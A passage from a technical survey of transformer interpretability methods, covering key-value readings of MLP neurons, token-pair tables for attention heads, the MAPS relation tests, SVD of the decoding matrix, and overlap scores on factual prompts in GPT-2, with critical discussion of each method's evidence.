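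Another approach is to train a model so that its parts are easier to interpret. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, replaces ordinary MLP neurons with pairs of detectors $A$ and $B$, each with a value between 0 and 1. The products $AB$ and $A(1-B)$ then stand for "A and B" and "A but not B". He bounds the attention values in a similar way. To get clear yes-or-no detectors, one can penalise values in the middle of the range by adding $v(1-v)$ to the training loss, but the average of this penalty is

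$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

where $\mu$ is the detector's average value. A detector that is always 0 or always 1 has no penalty at all and is also useless. Oskin therefore adds a term that requires each detector's value to vary between inputs. In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP detectors and 50% of the attention value channels were both decisive and responsive to context, with language-modelling quality on a par with an ordinary transformer.

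Even in this model, the plain projection of a unit's output is unreadable in the middle layers, so Oskin uses a tuned lens there. With that correction, most MLP detectors respond selectively to particular inputs, but only about half decode to a recognisable category of words, so a clear detector doesn't guarantee a readable output. The detectors that don't decode to a category tend to be the more abstract ones.

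Researchers can also train every layer to be directly decodable, as they do when they want a model to stop early on easy inputs. When Oskin tried this on his GPT-2-sized models, perplexity and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, but the hidden states effectively used only about 14 dimensions before the answer appeared, down from about 25.

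## Weights read without running the model: MLP neurons and attention heads

Researchers can project many of a model's weights onto the vocabulary in the same way as hidden states, but without running the model on a prompt. These projections do not depend on the input text, whereas an experiment that runs the model can miss what a component does on texts outside the sample. However, a weight's projection does not show which texts activate the component.

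### MLP neurons as keys and values

With $k_i$ for column $i$ of the MLP's first matrix and $v_i$ for row $i$ of its second, the MLP's sum over neurons is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and three co-authors pointed out that this is almost the formula for a neural memory, an older design in which a network compares its input with a list of stored keys and returns a blend of the matching values. The one difference is that a neural memory applies a softmax to the matches, so the weights in the blend sum to one, whereas an MLP can have many strongly active neurons at once, or hardly any. Geva and her co-authors conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that its value holds a distribution over the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

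These values are the neurons' fixed output vectors, not memory values. The sum omits two biases, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes out. One shifts the input to each neuron's activation function. The other, which no list of neurons includes, adds the same vector to the MLP's output on every input.

### What the output vectors promote

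Suppose a neuron has activation $m$ and output vector $v$. Adding $mv$ to the hidden state $x$ changes the probability of token $w$ as follows:

$$p(w \mid x + mv) \;\propto\; e^{x \cdot D_w}\, e^{m\,(v \cdot D_w)}$$

The neuron multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by a factor specific to that token. If $v \cdot D_w$ is 0.5 for "Tokyo" and −0.2 for "the", an activation of 2 multiplies the odds of "Tokyo" against "the" by about four, and an activation of 0.1 raises them by 7%. Projecting the output vector onto the vocabulary gives the 0.5 and the −0.2, but finding the activation requires running the model on a prompt.

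Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived this formula without the final layer norm and checked that their findings hold with it. To test whether people can interpret the projections, they picked ten random neurons from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing looked at the top 30 tokens for each neuron's output vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens. They classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, for WikiLM, names. One GPT-2 list includes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another includes "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

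The table shows the share of top tokens that fit a pattern. The first and last rows exclude patterns made up only of function words or punctuation.

| Projected vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The random vectors are an important control because people will find some pattern in almost any 30 words. In GPT-2, the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern was a little more than twice as high for real neurons as for random vectors. The difference was larger for semantic patterns alone, at 24.9% against 4%. Still, nearly two thirds of the real neurons' top tokens fitted no pattern that the students could name. Geva and colleagues think the true share that fit a pattern is higher, because many tokens are fragments of words and some patterns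 take outside knowledge to spot, such as a list of European villages near rivers.

The last row is a problem for anyone following a prediction through the model. GPT-2 adds the whole MLP output to the residual stream, and this sum over thousands of neurons is harder to read than the individual neurons' contributions.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether neurons mostly raise the scores of good candidates or lower those of bad ones. They ran the 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples and recorded the scores that the ten most influential neurons in a layer gave to particular tokens. When the model's eventual answer moved into first place and stayed there, the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a leading token lost its place, these scores averaged 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean score was close to zero. So tokens seem to lose first place mainly because neurons promote other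 tokens above them. The last two layers are an exception, because a small group of neurons there, which promote rare tokens or function words, gives some very large positive and negative scores.

### Using the neurons: toxicity and early exit

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Geva and colleagues searched the lists for neurons with coherent sets of positive words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They then fixed the activations of ten of them at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extreme responses, this cut the share of toxic continuations by 47%, from 58.5% to 30.8%. Banning a list of words cut it by 20%, and self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that become likelier when the model is asked for toxic text, cut it by 37%. The neuron method made GPT-2 a somewhat worse language model. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, compared with 23.9 for self-debiasing.

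Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than the annotation that the lists reflect what the neurons do. The effect seems to depend on the particular words in the lists, not just on forcing any ten neurons to a high value. When an automatic toxicity grader chose the ten neurons by the non-toxic words in their lists, toxicity fell by only 10%.

The second application stops the computation early when the prediction will no longer change. Geva and colleagues tested it on WikiLM, not GPT-2. They grouped output vectors by direction and recorded which groups were dominant when a prediction settled. On new text, the model stopped as soon as the dominant groups resembled those. It gave the same answer as the full model 94.1% of the time and skipped 20% of the layers on average. Simple classifiers on the hidden states performed about as well, matching the full model 94.4% of the time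 and skipping 18.8% of the layers. The rule's success shows that the active neurons carry information about whether the model has finished. It doesn't show whether their word lists mean anything, because the rule never projects anything onto the vocabulary.

### Attention heads as tables of token pairs

What an attention head writes depends on the token it attends to, so it can be described by a table with one row for each possible source token, but not by a single list of words. Elhage and colleagues had read such tables in models with at most two layers of attention and no MLPs. Dar and colleagues extended the idea to all the weights of GPT-2, working mostly with the 24-layer version.

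With $W_{VO}$ for the head's OV product and $x$ for the normalised hidden state of the token it attends to, the head's output projects to the scores $xW_{VO}D$. The output is now in terms of words, but the input is still a vector. Suppose there is a matrix $D'$ that undoes the projection, so that $DD'$ is the identity. Then $x = (xD)D'$, and

$$xW_{VO}D = (xD)\,\big(D'\,W_{VO}\,D\big)$$

The first factor is the list of word scores read from the source token. The second is a matrix with a row and a column for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries. The entry in row "Japan" and column "Tokyo" is how much the head adds to the score of "Tokyo" for each unit of "Japan" in the source token's scores.

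The QK product works the same way, except that both of its sides are inputs:

$$x_t W_{QK}\, x_i^\top = (x_tD)\,\big(D'\,W_{QK}\,D'^\top\big)\,(x_iD)^\top$$

This table shows how strongly one token attends to another. Dar and colleagues then replace $D'$ with the transpose of the decoding matrix, which in GPT-2 is the embedding matrix $E$, so the two tables become $E\,W_{VO}\,D$ and $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$.

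After that replacement, each row of the OV table has a simple meaning. One takes a token's embedding, sends it through the head and decodes the result. The toy model with three coordinates shows this if we add "Japan" at $(0, 1, 1)$ and "England" at $(0, 1, -1)$, and a head with

$$W_{VO} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head turns "Japan" into $(1, 0, -1)$, which is the vector of "Tokyo", and "England" into $(1, 1, 0)$, the vector of "London". Part of its table is:

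| Source token | Tokyo | London | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| England | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

### Why the transpose, and what happened to layer norm

Replacing $D'$ with a transpose seems hard to justify, because the usual inverse, the pseudo-inverse, makes the equations above hold exactly. The transpose would do so, up to a constant factor, only if the token vectors were spread evenly over all directions, and in GPT-2 they are not.

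Readers look at only the top few of the 50,257 vocabulary scores, so Dar and colleagues wanted a projection whose top entries alone represent the vector well. To compare the transpose and the pseudo-inverse, they took pairs from 300 random vectors and projected one of each pair with the decoding matrix and the other with the candidate inverse. They kept only 1,000 entries of each result, then compared the dot products of the shortened lists with those of the original vectors. The agreement was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse does better with much longer lists. In the 36-layer GPT-2 large, it was erratic but often better than the transpose on short lists too, so the choice between them is practical and depends on the model.

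A more direct argument for the transpose is that the dot product of an MLP neuron's key with the embedding of "coffee" is the match the neuron would compute if that embedding were its input. Ranking tokens by this number shows which words the neuron would respond to. However, the hidden state for "coffee" has changed a great deal by layer 20, and neither kind of inverse corrects for that.

Dar and colleagues also leave out layer norm, which for a weight table means ignoring it both where the head reads the residual stream and before the final decoding. Leaving out the learned gain at the input assumes that it does not change which tokens a head responds to most. They found that projected weights were readable without layer norm, but they applied it when projecting hidden states because it improved the readings.

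### How good is the evidence for the tables?

In the 24-layer GPT-2, head 13 in layer 19 pairs the start of a word with its last token, as in "G" with "vernment" and "R" with "senal". Head 9 in layer 20 pairs "on" with "behalf" and "during" with "periods". Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from the model's 384 and printed the 50 largest entries of each, so the examples do not show how many heads are readable.

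An MLP neuron's key and output vector share more top tokens than randomly matched pairs do, which fits the idea that a neuron detects a topic and then promotes it. But in only about 5% of neurons do the two share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens.

In another experiment, Dar and colleagues trained the last three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Many of the changes read as words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This held for the query, key and value matrices and for the MLP keys, but not for the attention output matrix or the MLP output vectors. That is odd, since those weights write directly to the residual stream and should be the easiest to read. Dar and colleagues call the result curious and do not explain it.

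The most ambitious test moved a classifier from one model to another. If all models with the same vocabulary compute in terms of words, then projecting a hidden state from model A onto the vocabulary and back into model B should produce a state that B can use. This conversion multiplies the hidden state by $D_A D_B^{+}$, where $D_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $D_B$. Dar and colleagues fed converted states from the 24-layer GPT-2 into the three film-review layers of the 12-layer one, with no further training. Three of the 11 random seeds reached about 70% accuracy on IMDB reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and the other eight did no better than guessing.

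A success rate of roughly 30% is hard to interpret. The three successes are unlikely to be luck, so the vocabulary does carry some shared information between the models. But they occurred only with states from the top layers, where hidden states are already close to the vocabulary. The conversion also uses the exact inverse, so it does not test the transposed tables.

### MAPS: from country to capital

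Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, replaced hand-picked heads with a fixed test that they ran on every head of six models, including the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Their method, called MAPS, uses the same OV table:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,D$$

In models with separate embedding and decoding matrices, such as Pythia, the rows come from the embedding matrix and the columns from the decoding matrix. For five of the six models, the embeddings also go through the first MLP before the table is built, except for heads in the first layer. Later heads never receive a raw embedding, so this step brings the rows a little closer to their actual input.

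To test for a relation such as country to capital, one needs a list of pairs like (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) in which both words are single tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 43 of them in the dataset. For each country $s$ with capital $t$, one takes the country's row $m_s$ of the table and checks whether the capital is among the $k$ highest entries. With $P_R$ for the set of pairs, the head's score for the relation $R$ is

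$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|P_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in P_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\,\big]$$

For GPT-2, $k$ is 10 (or 1 for relations in which the head copies a word). Elhelo and Geva say that a head implements a relation if its score is at least 15%, or seven of the 43 countries here. This is well above chance, because a capital is very unlikely to land in the top ten of 50,257 tokens by accident. They checked the threshold with matrices of random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2 XL, five out of 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 real heads. In the other models, no random matrix passed. Sixty heads in GPT-2 XL pass for country to capital, and the best one scores 98%.

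Elhelo and Geva then compared the table with what heads do on real text. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last token, and counted how often the capital was in the top $k$. For country to capital in GPT-2 XL, the correlation across heads between this count and the table's score was 0.98 when each head could attend only to the country, and 0.88 with normal attention. Correlations were also high for most relations in most models. However, both scores go through the decoding matrix, so they would share any distortion it introduces.

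Ablation avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The capital of ⟨country⟩ is" and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. The table shows the accuracy with all heads, without the country-to-capital heads, and without an equal number of other heads chosen at random.

| Model | Heads removed | All heads | Without relation heads | Without random heads |
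|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

These effects are large, given that the researchers found the heads without running the model. They are less informative about the 15% threshold, because only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass it for this relation, but the researchers removed the 75 highest-ranked heads, including some with much lower scores.

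The random heads are also a weak baseline because they come from anywhere in the model, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, where removing *any* 75 heads might do more damage. Testing other relations is a better check. Pythia 12B's accuracy on those went from 0.89 to 0.90 with the same 75 heads removed, so the heads do seem to matter for capitals in particular. In other cases, the effect was less specific. Removing GPT-2 XL's heads for "object to superclass" (tiger to animal) lowered accuracy on that task from 0.71 to 0.32, but also lowered accuracy on the control task from 0.71 to 0.41.

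### Relations that the tables miss

The tables are of little use for some relations, such as mapping a word to its last letter ("bend" to "d"). In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the table and the head outputs was 0.67 when heads could attend only to the word, and 0.36 with normal attention. In GPT-2 XL, no head scores above 5%. One reason may be that no single head performs the task. Llama-3.1 70B gave the right last letter 92% of the time, though only two of its 5,120 heads pass the threshold, and it was still right 76% of the time after the researchers removed the 250 highest-scoring heads.

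Results for the product-to-company relation ("Xbox" to "Microsoft") depend on the model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.49, and only one head passed. In GPT-2 XL, they were 0.96 and 0.91, 24 heads passed, and removing the top 73 cut accuracy from 0.40 to 0.08. For a few relations, removing the heads that MAPS identified did not reduce the Llama models' accuracy. Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 0.98 on matching nouns to their pronouns, and its English-to-Spanish accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.97. Elhelo and Geva report that in nine of 11 relations, removing the identified heads still lowered Llama's accuracy more than removing random heads did, and more than it lowered accuracy on control tasks.

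MAPS can test only for relations that someone has thought of. To find others, Elhelo and Geva looked for the tokens that a head affects most, measured by how much longer or shorter the embedding becomes when the head's OV product multiplies it:

$$\sigma_s = \frac{\lVert e_s W_{VO} \rVert}{\lVert e_s \rVert}$$

For the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, they listed the top five entries in each row and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another, in GPT-2 XL, links science-fiction words such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber".

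GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. The rate was 60 to 96% in middle and upper layers and 20 to 60% in the early and last ones. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. Of the errors, 87% were descriptions of patterns that the students could not see. If the sample is typical, the share of heads with a visible pattern is closer to half.

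The results also depend heavily on how entries are picked from the table. Dar and colleagues took the largest entries overall, which favours tokens with long embedding vectors. In GPT-2 XL, the sets from the two procedures have an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each head has billions of entries, so an accurate list of 50 may still not represent what the head does.

### Singular vectors, including those of the decoding matrix

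A head's OV product is also a sum of 64 simpler pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. Dar and colleagues read these pieces off directly, from the columns of the value matrix and the rows of the output matrix. But for any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $R$,

$$W_V W_O = (W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O)$$

so the same head can have completely different columns and rows. An MLP does not have this freedom, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

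*Singular value decomposition* offers a less arbitrary choice. It splits a matrix into pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. If no two strengths are equal, the directions are unique, except that the signs of both directions in a piece can be flipped together. In 2022 Millidge and Black projected these directions, called singular vectors, onto the vocabulary for head and MLP matrices and had a language model interpret them. Elhelo and Geva object that this ignores which inputs a head maps to which outputs. A single list of words for each direction does lose the link from "Japan" to "Tokyo".

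Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the decomposition to the decoding matrix itself in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B:

$$D^\top = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, $s_i$ is its strength, and $u_i$ has one number for each vocabulary token. If a normalised hidden state has a component $c$ along $v_i$, the model adds $c\,s_i\,u_i$ to the token scores. Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest values in $u_i$ for each of the 30 strongest directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the listed tokens are punctuation and function words for the first direction, and terms such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED" for a later one. Two strong directions in Gemma-2-2B give old English spellings with the long s, like "itſelf", and several in Qwen2.5-1.5B give Korean characters.

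This affects every projection in these models. Gemma's first singular value is 410 and its second is 107, so a hidden-state component of the same size has almost four times the effect along the first direction. Tokens favoured by a strong direction can therefore appear in the projections of many unrelated vectors.

Because the old spellings form such a tight cluster, Miyashita concludes that digitised historical documents had a dominant influence on Gemma's decoding matrix. That doesn't follow, because the paper also reports that tokens which hardly occur in training can end up with nearly identical vectors. A tight cluster of odd spellings might just as well mean that the model rarely saw them. The sign of each $u_i$ is also arbitrary, so its lowest tokens are as informative as its highest, but the paper's code prints only the highest. Miyashita also doesn't check whether hidden states ever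 point strongly in these directions.

### When a head is used

The OV table does not show whether a head attends to a given token. The QK table is a poor guide to this, and MAPS doesn't use the QK product. A table of word pairs leaves out position, so it can't show that a head always attends to the previous token. Because of the softmax, the attention that "Japan" receives also depends on how strongly every other token in the prompt matches the query. And the hidden states being matched already contain information from the surrounding text.

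In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that MAPS could classify implement relations from more than one of its four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). A head might both map countries to capitals and copy names, and the catalogue does not show which it is doing in a particular sentence.

In the smallest GPT-2, head 11 in layer 8 (counting layers from zero) has a name-copying score of 0.88 in its table. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, the name was among the head's top outputs only 23% of the time. This rose to 92% when the prompt first gave two examples of a name followed by an arrow and the same name. Elhelo and Geva made this head, and others that an earlier study of name copying had not identified, attend to the name. The table scores then had a correlation of 0.94 with the heads' actual outputs. The tables accurately described what these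 heads write when they attend to a name, but whether they attend to it depended on the prompt.

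## From memory values to attention output on factual prompts

An attention head's table of token pairs shows what the head would write if it attended to a given word. Finding out what it writes on an actual prompt requires running the model and recording its vectors. Katz and Belinkov did this for GPT-2's attention blocks. They decoded the memory values each head recalls, the heads' results and the whole block's output into words, and counted how many words these vectors share.

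### CounterFact and the overlap score

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements from Meng and colleagues (2022). One prompt is "The capital of Norway is", and its answer is "Oslo". GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks with 16 heads each, gets about 8% of the prompts right, and the 48-block GPT-2 XL about 14%. Many of the wrong answers are function words such as "the", which may also continue the sentence well. Katz and Belinkov avoided these cases by sampling 100 prompts that GPT-2 medium answers correctly. They recorded the vectors from the last forward pass, in which the model produces the answer.

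To compare two vectors, they applied the logit lens to both and took the $k$ highest-ranked tokens of each. The overlap score, which they adopted from Dar and colleagues, is the share of tokens that appear in both lists:

$$I_k(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\big|\,\mathrm{top}_k(LL(x_1)) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(LL(x_2))\,\big|}{k}$$

If the top three tokens are "Tokyo", "Japan" and "Osaka" for one vector and "Japan", "Tokyo" and "Kyoto" for the other, $I_3$ is 2/3. Katz and Belinkov used $k = 50$ throughout.

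Two random sets of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary share $50 \times 50 / 50{,}257 \approx 0.05$ tokens on average, which gives an $I_{50}$ of 0.001. The average for the lens readings of two random vectors is 0.002, because the decoding step tends to rank some tokens highly whatever the vector. A single shared token gives 0.02, ten times that average, so a score can be far above chance while the two lists have almost nothing in common. Katz and Belinkov call two vectors semantically aligned if the score is "relatively high (close to 1)", but they don't set a threshold.

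The score ignores the order of tokens within the lists and, as the paper acknowledges, treats two tokens with the same meaning as different. It also ignores the lengths of the vectors because the lens ignores them.

### Which heads share words with the block's output

A head's result has 64 coordinates, too few for the decoding matrix. Katz and Belinkov tried two ways around this. In the first, they put the 64 numbers into the head's slots in a full-length vector of zeros and projected that vector onto the vocabulary. The resulting words had no noticeable overlap with those of the attention output, the hidden state after the block or the model's final hidden state. In the second, they multiplied the result by the head's slice of the output matrix $W_O$ before projecting it. These words did overlap, and the overlap grew in deeper layers, with some drop in the last few. They conclude that the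 64 numbers serve as coefficients for the rows of $W_O$ and are not themselves in the space where words are readable.

The failure of the direct projection is unsurprising, since a head's 64 coordinates have no fixed meaning, but it is a useful control. The same lens on the same prompts gave almost no overlap without $W_O$, so the overlap with $W_O$ cannot come only from the lens's preference for certain tokens.

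The average over all heads hides large differences between them. The lengths of the heads' vectors vary from prompt to prompt, so Katz and Belinkov ranked the heads in each block by vector length after multiplication by $W_O$. Only the few heads with the longest vectors had words in common with the output of their attention block. Katz and Belinkov describe the block as a "selective association gate", which makes a few heads dominant and so selects which heads' words reach the residual stream.

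### Which memory values share words with the head

They then repeated the comparison one step earlier, between each head and the memory values it sums. The values with higher attention scores had more words in common with the head. In a more detailed breakdown, only the top one to three values had any overlap, starting around the fourth layer, and the rest had almost none, on prompts of up to 14 tokens. After the first few layers this held for all heads, not just for a few dominant ones. (The main text says that they ranked the values by attention score, while the caption of the detailed breakdown says by norm. The two orders can differ.)

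Katz and Belinkov also checked how memory values relate to the words they came from. For each value, they measured the probability that the lens gives to the source token, such as "Japan" for a value computed from "Japan". This probability was above the chance level of nearly zero and rose in later layers.

In all these comparisons, the first four to six layers behaved differently from the rest and had low overlap. Earlier studies had found something similar, and Katz and Belinkov write that it is "yet to be fully understood".

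Katz and Belinkov repeated parts of the analysis on GPT-2 XL and saw the same patterns. They also reran it on random CounterFact prompts without checking the answers, and the curves were almost identical. The main difference was in the hidden states between blocks. When GPT-2 medium answered correctly, the lens gave the answer a high probability starting around the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, usually with a function word, that word had a moderate probability from earlier layers on. Katz and Belinkov suggest that the model may hold factual knowledge in deeper layers than it uses for function words.

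The unfiltered prompts show that the patterns do not depend on the choice of questions, but they also make the patterns less informative about facts. If the overlaps look the same when the model outputs "the", they describe how attention blocks combine vectors in general rather than how GPT-2 retrieves an answer such as "Oslo".

### "The capital of Japan is the city of"

Katz and Belinkov illustrate the process on this prompt with a drawing from their flow-graph tool. Before one of the attention blocks, the lens gives "Tokyo" a probability below 1%. The top token of the normalised vector that enters the block is "London", the wrong capital city. The block's two longest heads decode to "Yamato" (an old name for Japan) and other Japanese concepts, and to "cities". One memory value recalled from the token "Japan" decodes to words closely related to "Tokyo". After the model adds the block's output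 to the residual stream, the lens gives "Tokyo" a probability of 25%.

"Tokyo" is not the top token of either head, but it can still rank first when the model adds the two heads' outputs. The scores in this table are invented and use a shared scale so that they can be summed.

| | Tokyo | Yamato | cities | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yamato" head | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "cities" head | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
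| Sum | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Adding the heads' scores multiplies the odds, so the sum favours tokens that fit both heads, much as a search for "Japanese" and "city" would. This fits later work on factual recall. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies as finding that recall combines multiple mechanisms whose contributions add up. In the paper's own experiments, probes for the relation took as input what each head adds from each token. How concentrated a relation's signal was in individual heads depended on how specific the relation was, measured by the range of its possible answers.

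The example also shows a weakness of the overlap score. A head can be essential to the answer but overlap little with a final list of Japanese cities because most of its top 50 words are about samurai.

The probability of "Tokyo" rose from under 1% to 25%, so its odds rose at least 33-fold, from less than 1:99 to 1:3. The block must have raised its score by at least 3.5 points relative to the other tokens. The drawing doesn't show how much each head contributed, since longer vectors can still differ in how much they favour "Tokyo". It also doesn't show whether GPT-2 needed this block.

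In the drawing, one of the rows of $W_O$ with the largest coefficients has top words that are far from "Tokyo", but its coefficient is negative. A negative coefficient reverses the row's direction, so the model lowers the scores of the words at the top of the row's list and raises those at the bottom. Reading the list without the sign would give the opposite of the row's effect.

### Queries and keys

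Katz and Belinkov expected that queries, keys and memory values would also share words. For example, a head's query for the token "of" and its key for "Japan" might both decode to words about Japan. They projected the queries and keys directly, then repeated the projection after multiplying queries by the key matrix and keys by the query matrix, as in the QK product. Neither method showed notable overlap between queries and keys, or between keys and their corresponding memory values.

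They offer two explanations. The matrices might serve to connect different ideas, so that a key about sports leads to a value about the weather. Or queries and keys might use a different space from the rest of the model, since GPT-2 never adds them to the residual stream and uses only their dot products. They think the first explanation might be right because the key had a sensible reading in a few examples.

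The overlap test cannot decide between these explanations. With $q$ for the current token's query, $k_i$ for the key of token $i$, and $x_t$ and $x_i$ for the two tokens' normalised hidden states, the attention score before the softmax is proportional to

$$q\,k_i^\top = (q\,W_K^\top)\,x_i^\top = x_t\,(k_i\,W_Q^\top)^\top$$

$q\,W_K^\top$ describes the kind of *source* token that the query matches, and $k_i\,W_Q^\top$ describes the kind of *current* token that would attend to this source. For a head that attends to the country when the answer is a capital, the multiplied query should read as "Japan", "France" and "Egypt", and the multiplied key as "capital" and "city". Both would be readable, but their overlap would be zero. A better test would compare the multiplied query with the hidden states of the tokens that the head attends to.

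The null result for the direct projections is even less informative, because nothing ties the coordinates of queries and keys to the vocabulary.

### How much of the overlap is arithmetic?

An attention block's output is the sum of its heads, apart from a constant bias vector, and any sum resembles its largest terms. Suppose that the heads write vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{16}$ that are all at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Between head $j$ and the sum $s$ of all the heads, it is

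$$\cos(c_j, s) = \frac{\lVert c_j \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert c_i \rVert^2}}$$

If 16 head outputs are at right angles to each other, and one has length 3 while the other 15 have length 1, the long output has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{24} \approx 0.61$ to their sum, and each of the others has 0.20. The same calculation applies to memory values within a head. Suppose eight values are equally long and at right angles, and the head gives one token 65% of its attention and the others 5% each. That token's value then has a similarity of 0.98 to the head's result, and each of the others has 0.08.

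These numbers don't involve any words, so the long head and the sum would have similar top tokens under the lens even if both decoded to gibberish. The longest heads should therefore be expected to share words with the block's output, and the memory values with the most attention to share words with their head. The experiments do show that the terms are very unequal, since with 16 heads of equal length none would stand out. A suitable control would keep the measured lengths but give each head a random direction. The chance level of 0.002 doesn't serve this purpose because it is for two unrelated vectors.

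Agreement with the model's *final* hidden state is harder to explain this way. GPT-2 medium adds 48 attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, and a single head is a small part of one of them. When the words of a long head in a middle layer match the final ones, the head's share of the final sum probably doesn't explain the match, though it might in the last layers.

But the overlap could also arise because CounterFact covers a limited number of topics, such as capitals, languages and companies, and the model may promote words from these topics on every prompt. Katz and Belinkov's average hidden state at layer 15 had "English", "Microsoft" and "London" among its top ten tokens. If a head and the final state both contain such words whatever the question, they will overlap even if the head did not contribute to the answer. One could measure this by comparing a head's words on one prompt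 with the final words on another.

The same question arises for their other finding, that the outputs of successive attention blocks overlap heavily. Neither output is a term in the other, so the overlap isn't simply a result of addition. Neighbouring blocks may be promoting the same answer repeatedly, or they may all be promoting words that are common in the dataset.

Although the arithmetic is the same in every layer, memory values overlap little with their heads' results in the first four to six layers, probably because no single value dominates the result there. If attention were spread evenly over eight tokens with orthogonal values of equal length, each value would have a similarity of only 0.35 to the result. The lens also reads early hidden states badly, but this can't fully explain the low overlap. If one value dominated, it and the result would decode to the same words, even if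 those words were nonsense.

### Attention weight and the first token

Token $i$ adds $a_{ji}\,v_{ji}W_O^{\,j}$ to the residual stream through head $j$, so the size of its contribution is the attention weight times the length of the memory value after multiplication by $W_O^{\,j}$. A token with a high attention score can therefore contribute less than one with a lower score. For example, a token with 50% of the attention and a multiplied value of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.5, while a token with 20% and a multiplied value of length 5 contributes a vector of length 1.

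This matters because many heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern called an *attention sink*. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that 55.3% of the heads in an original GPT-2 model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. They don't state the model's size with this figure, but the vector lengths they plot beside it are for GPT-2 medium, Katz and Belinkov's main model. The rate may differ on short CounterFact prompts.

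The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden states are the same in every text that starts with that token. In "The capital of Japan is the city of", the memory values of the first "The" cannot contain anything about Japan. A head that attends mostly to this token writes nearly the same vector on every prompt that begins with "The". Ranking by attention would put the value from "The" first, and if that vector is long enough, it would share many words with the head's result. Such a head would raise the average overlap without passing on any fact. If the vector is very short, the top-ranked token would contribute little to the result.

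Baroni and colleagues also found that the first token's hidden state is close to ten times as long as other tokens' hidden states. Most of the growth happens at layer 3, where the length rises from about 500 to 3,600. Layer norm removes this length before the heads compute their values, so the first token's memory values need not be long. In a version of the model they had retrained to work without layer norm, the length stayed between roughly 300 and 500, but 45.3% of the heads still met the 30% criterion. The unusual length can therefore explain only part of the attention to the first token.

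### Blocking attention on factual prompts

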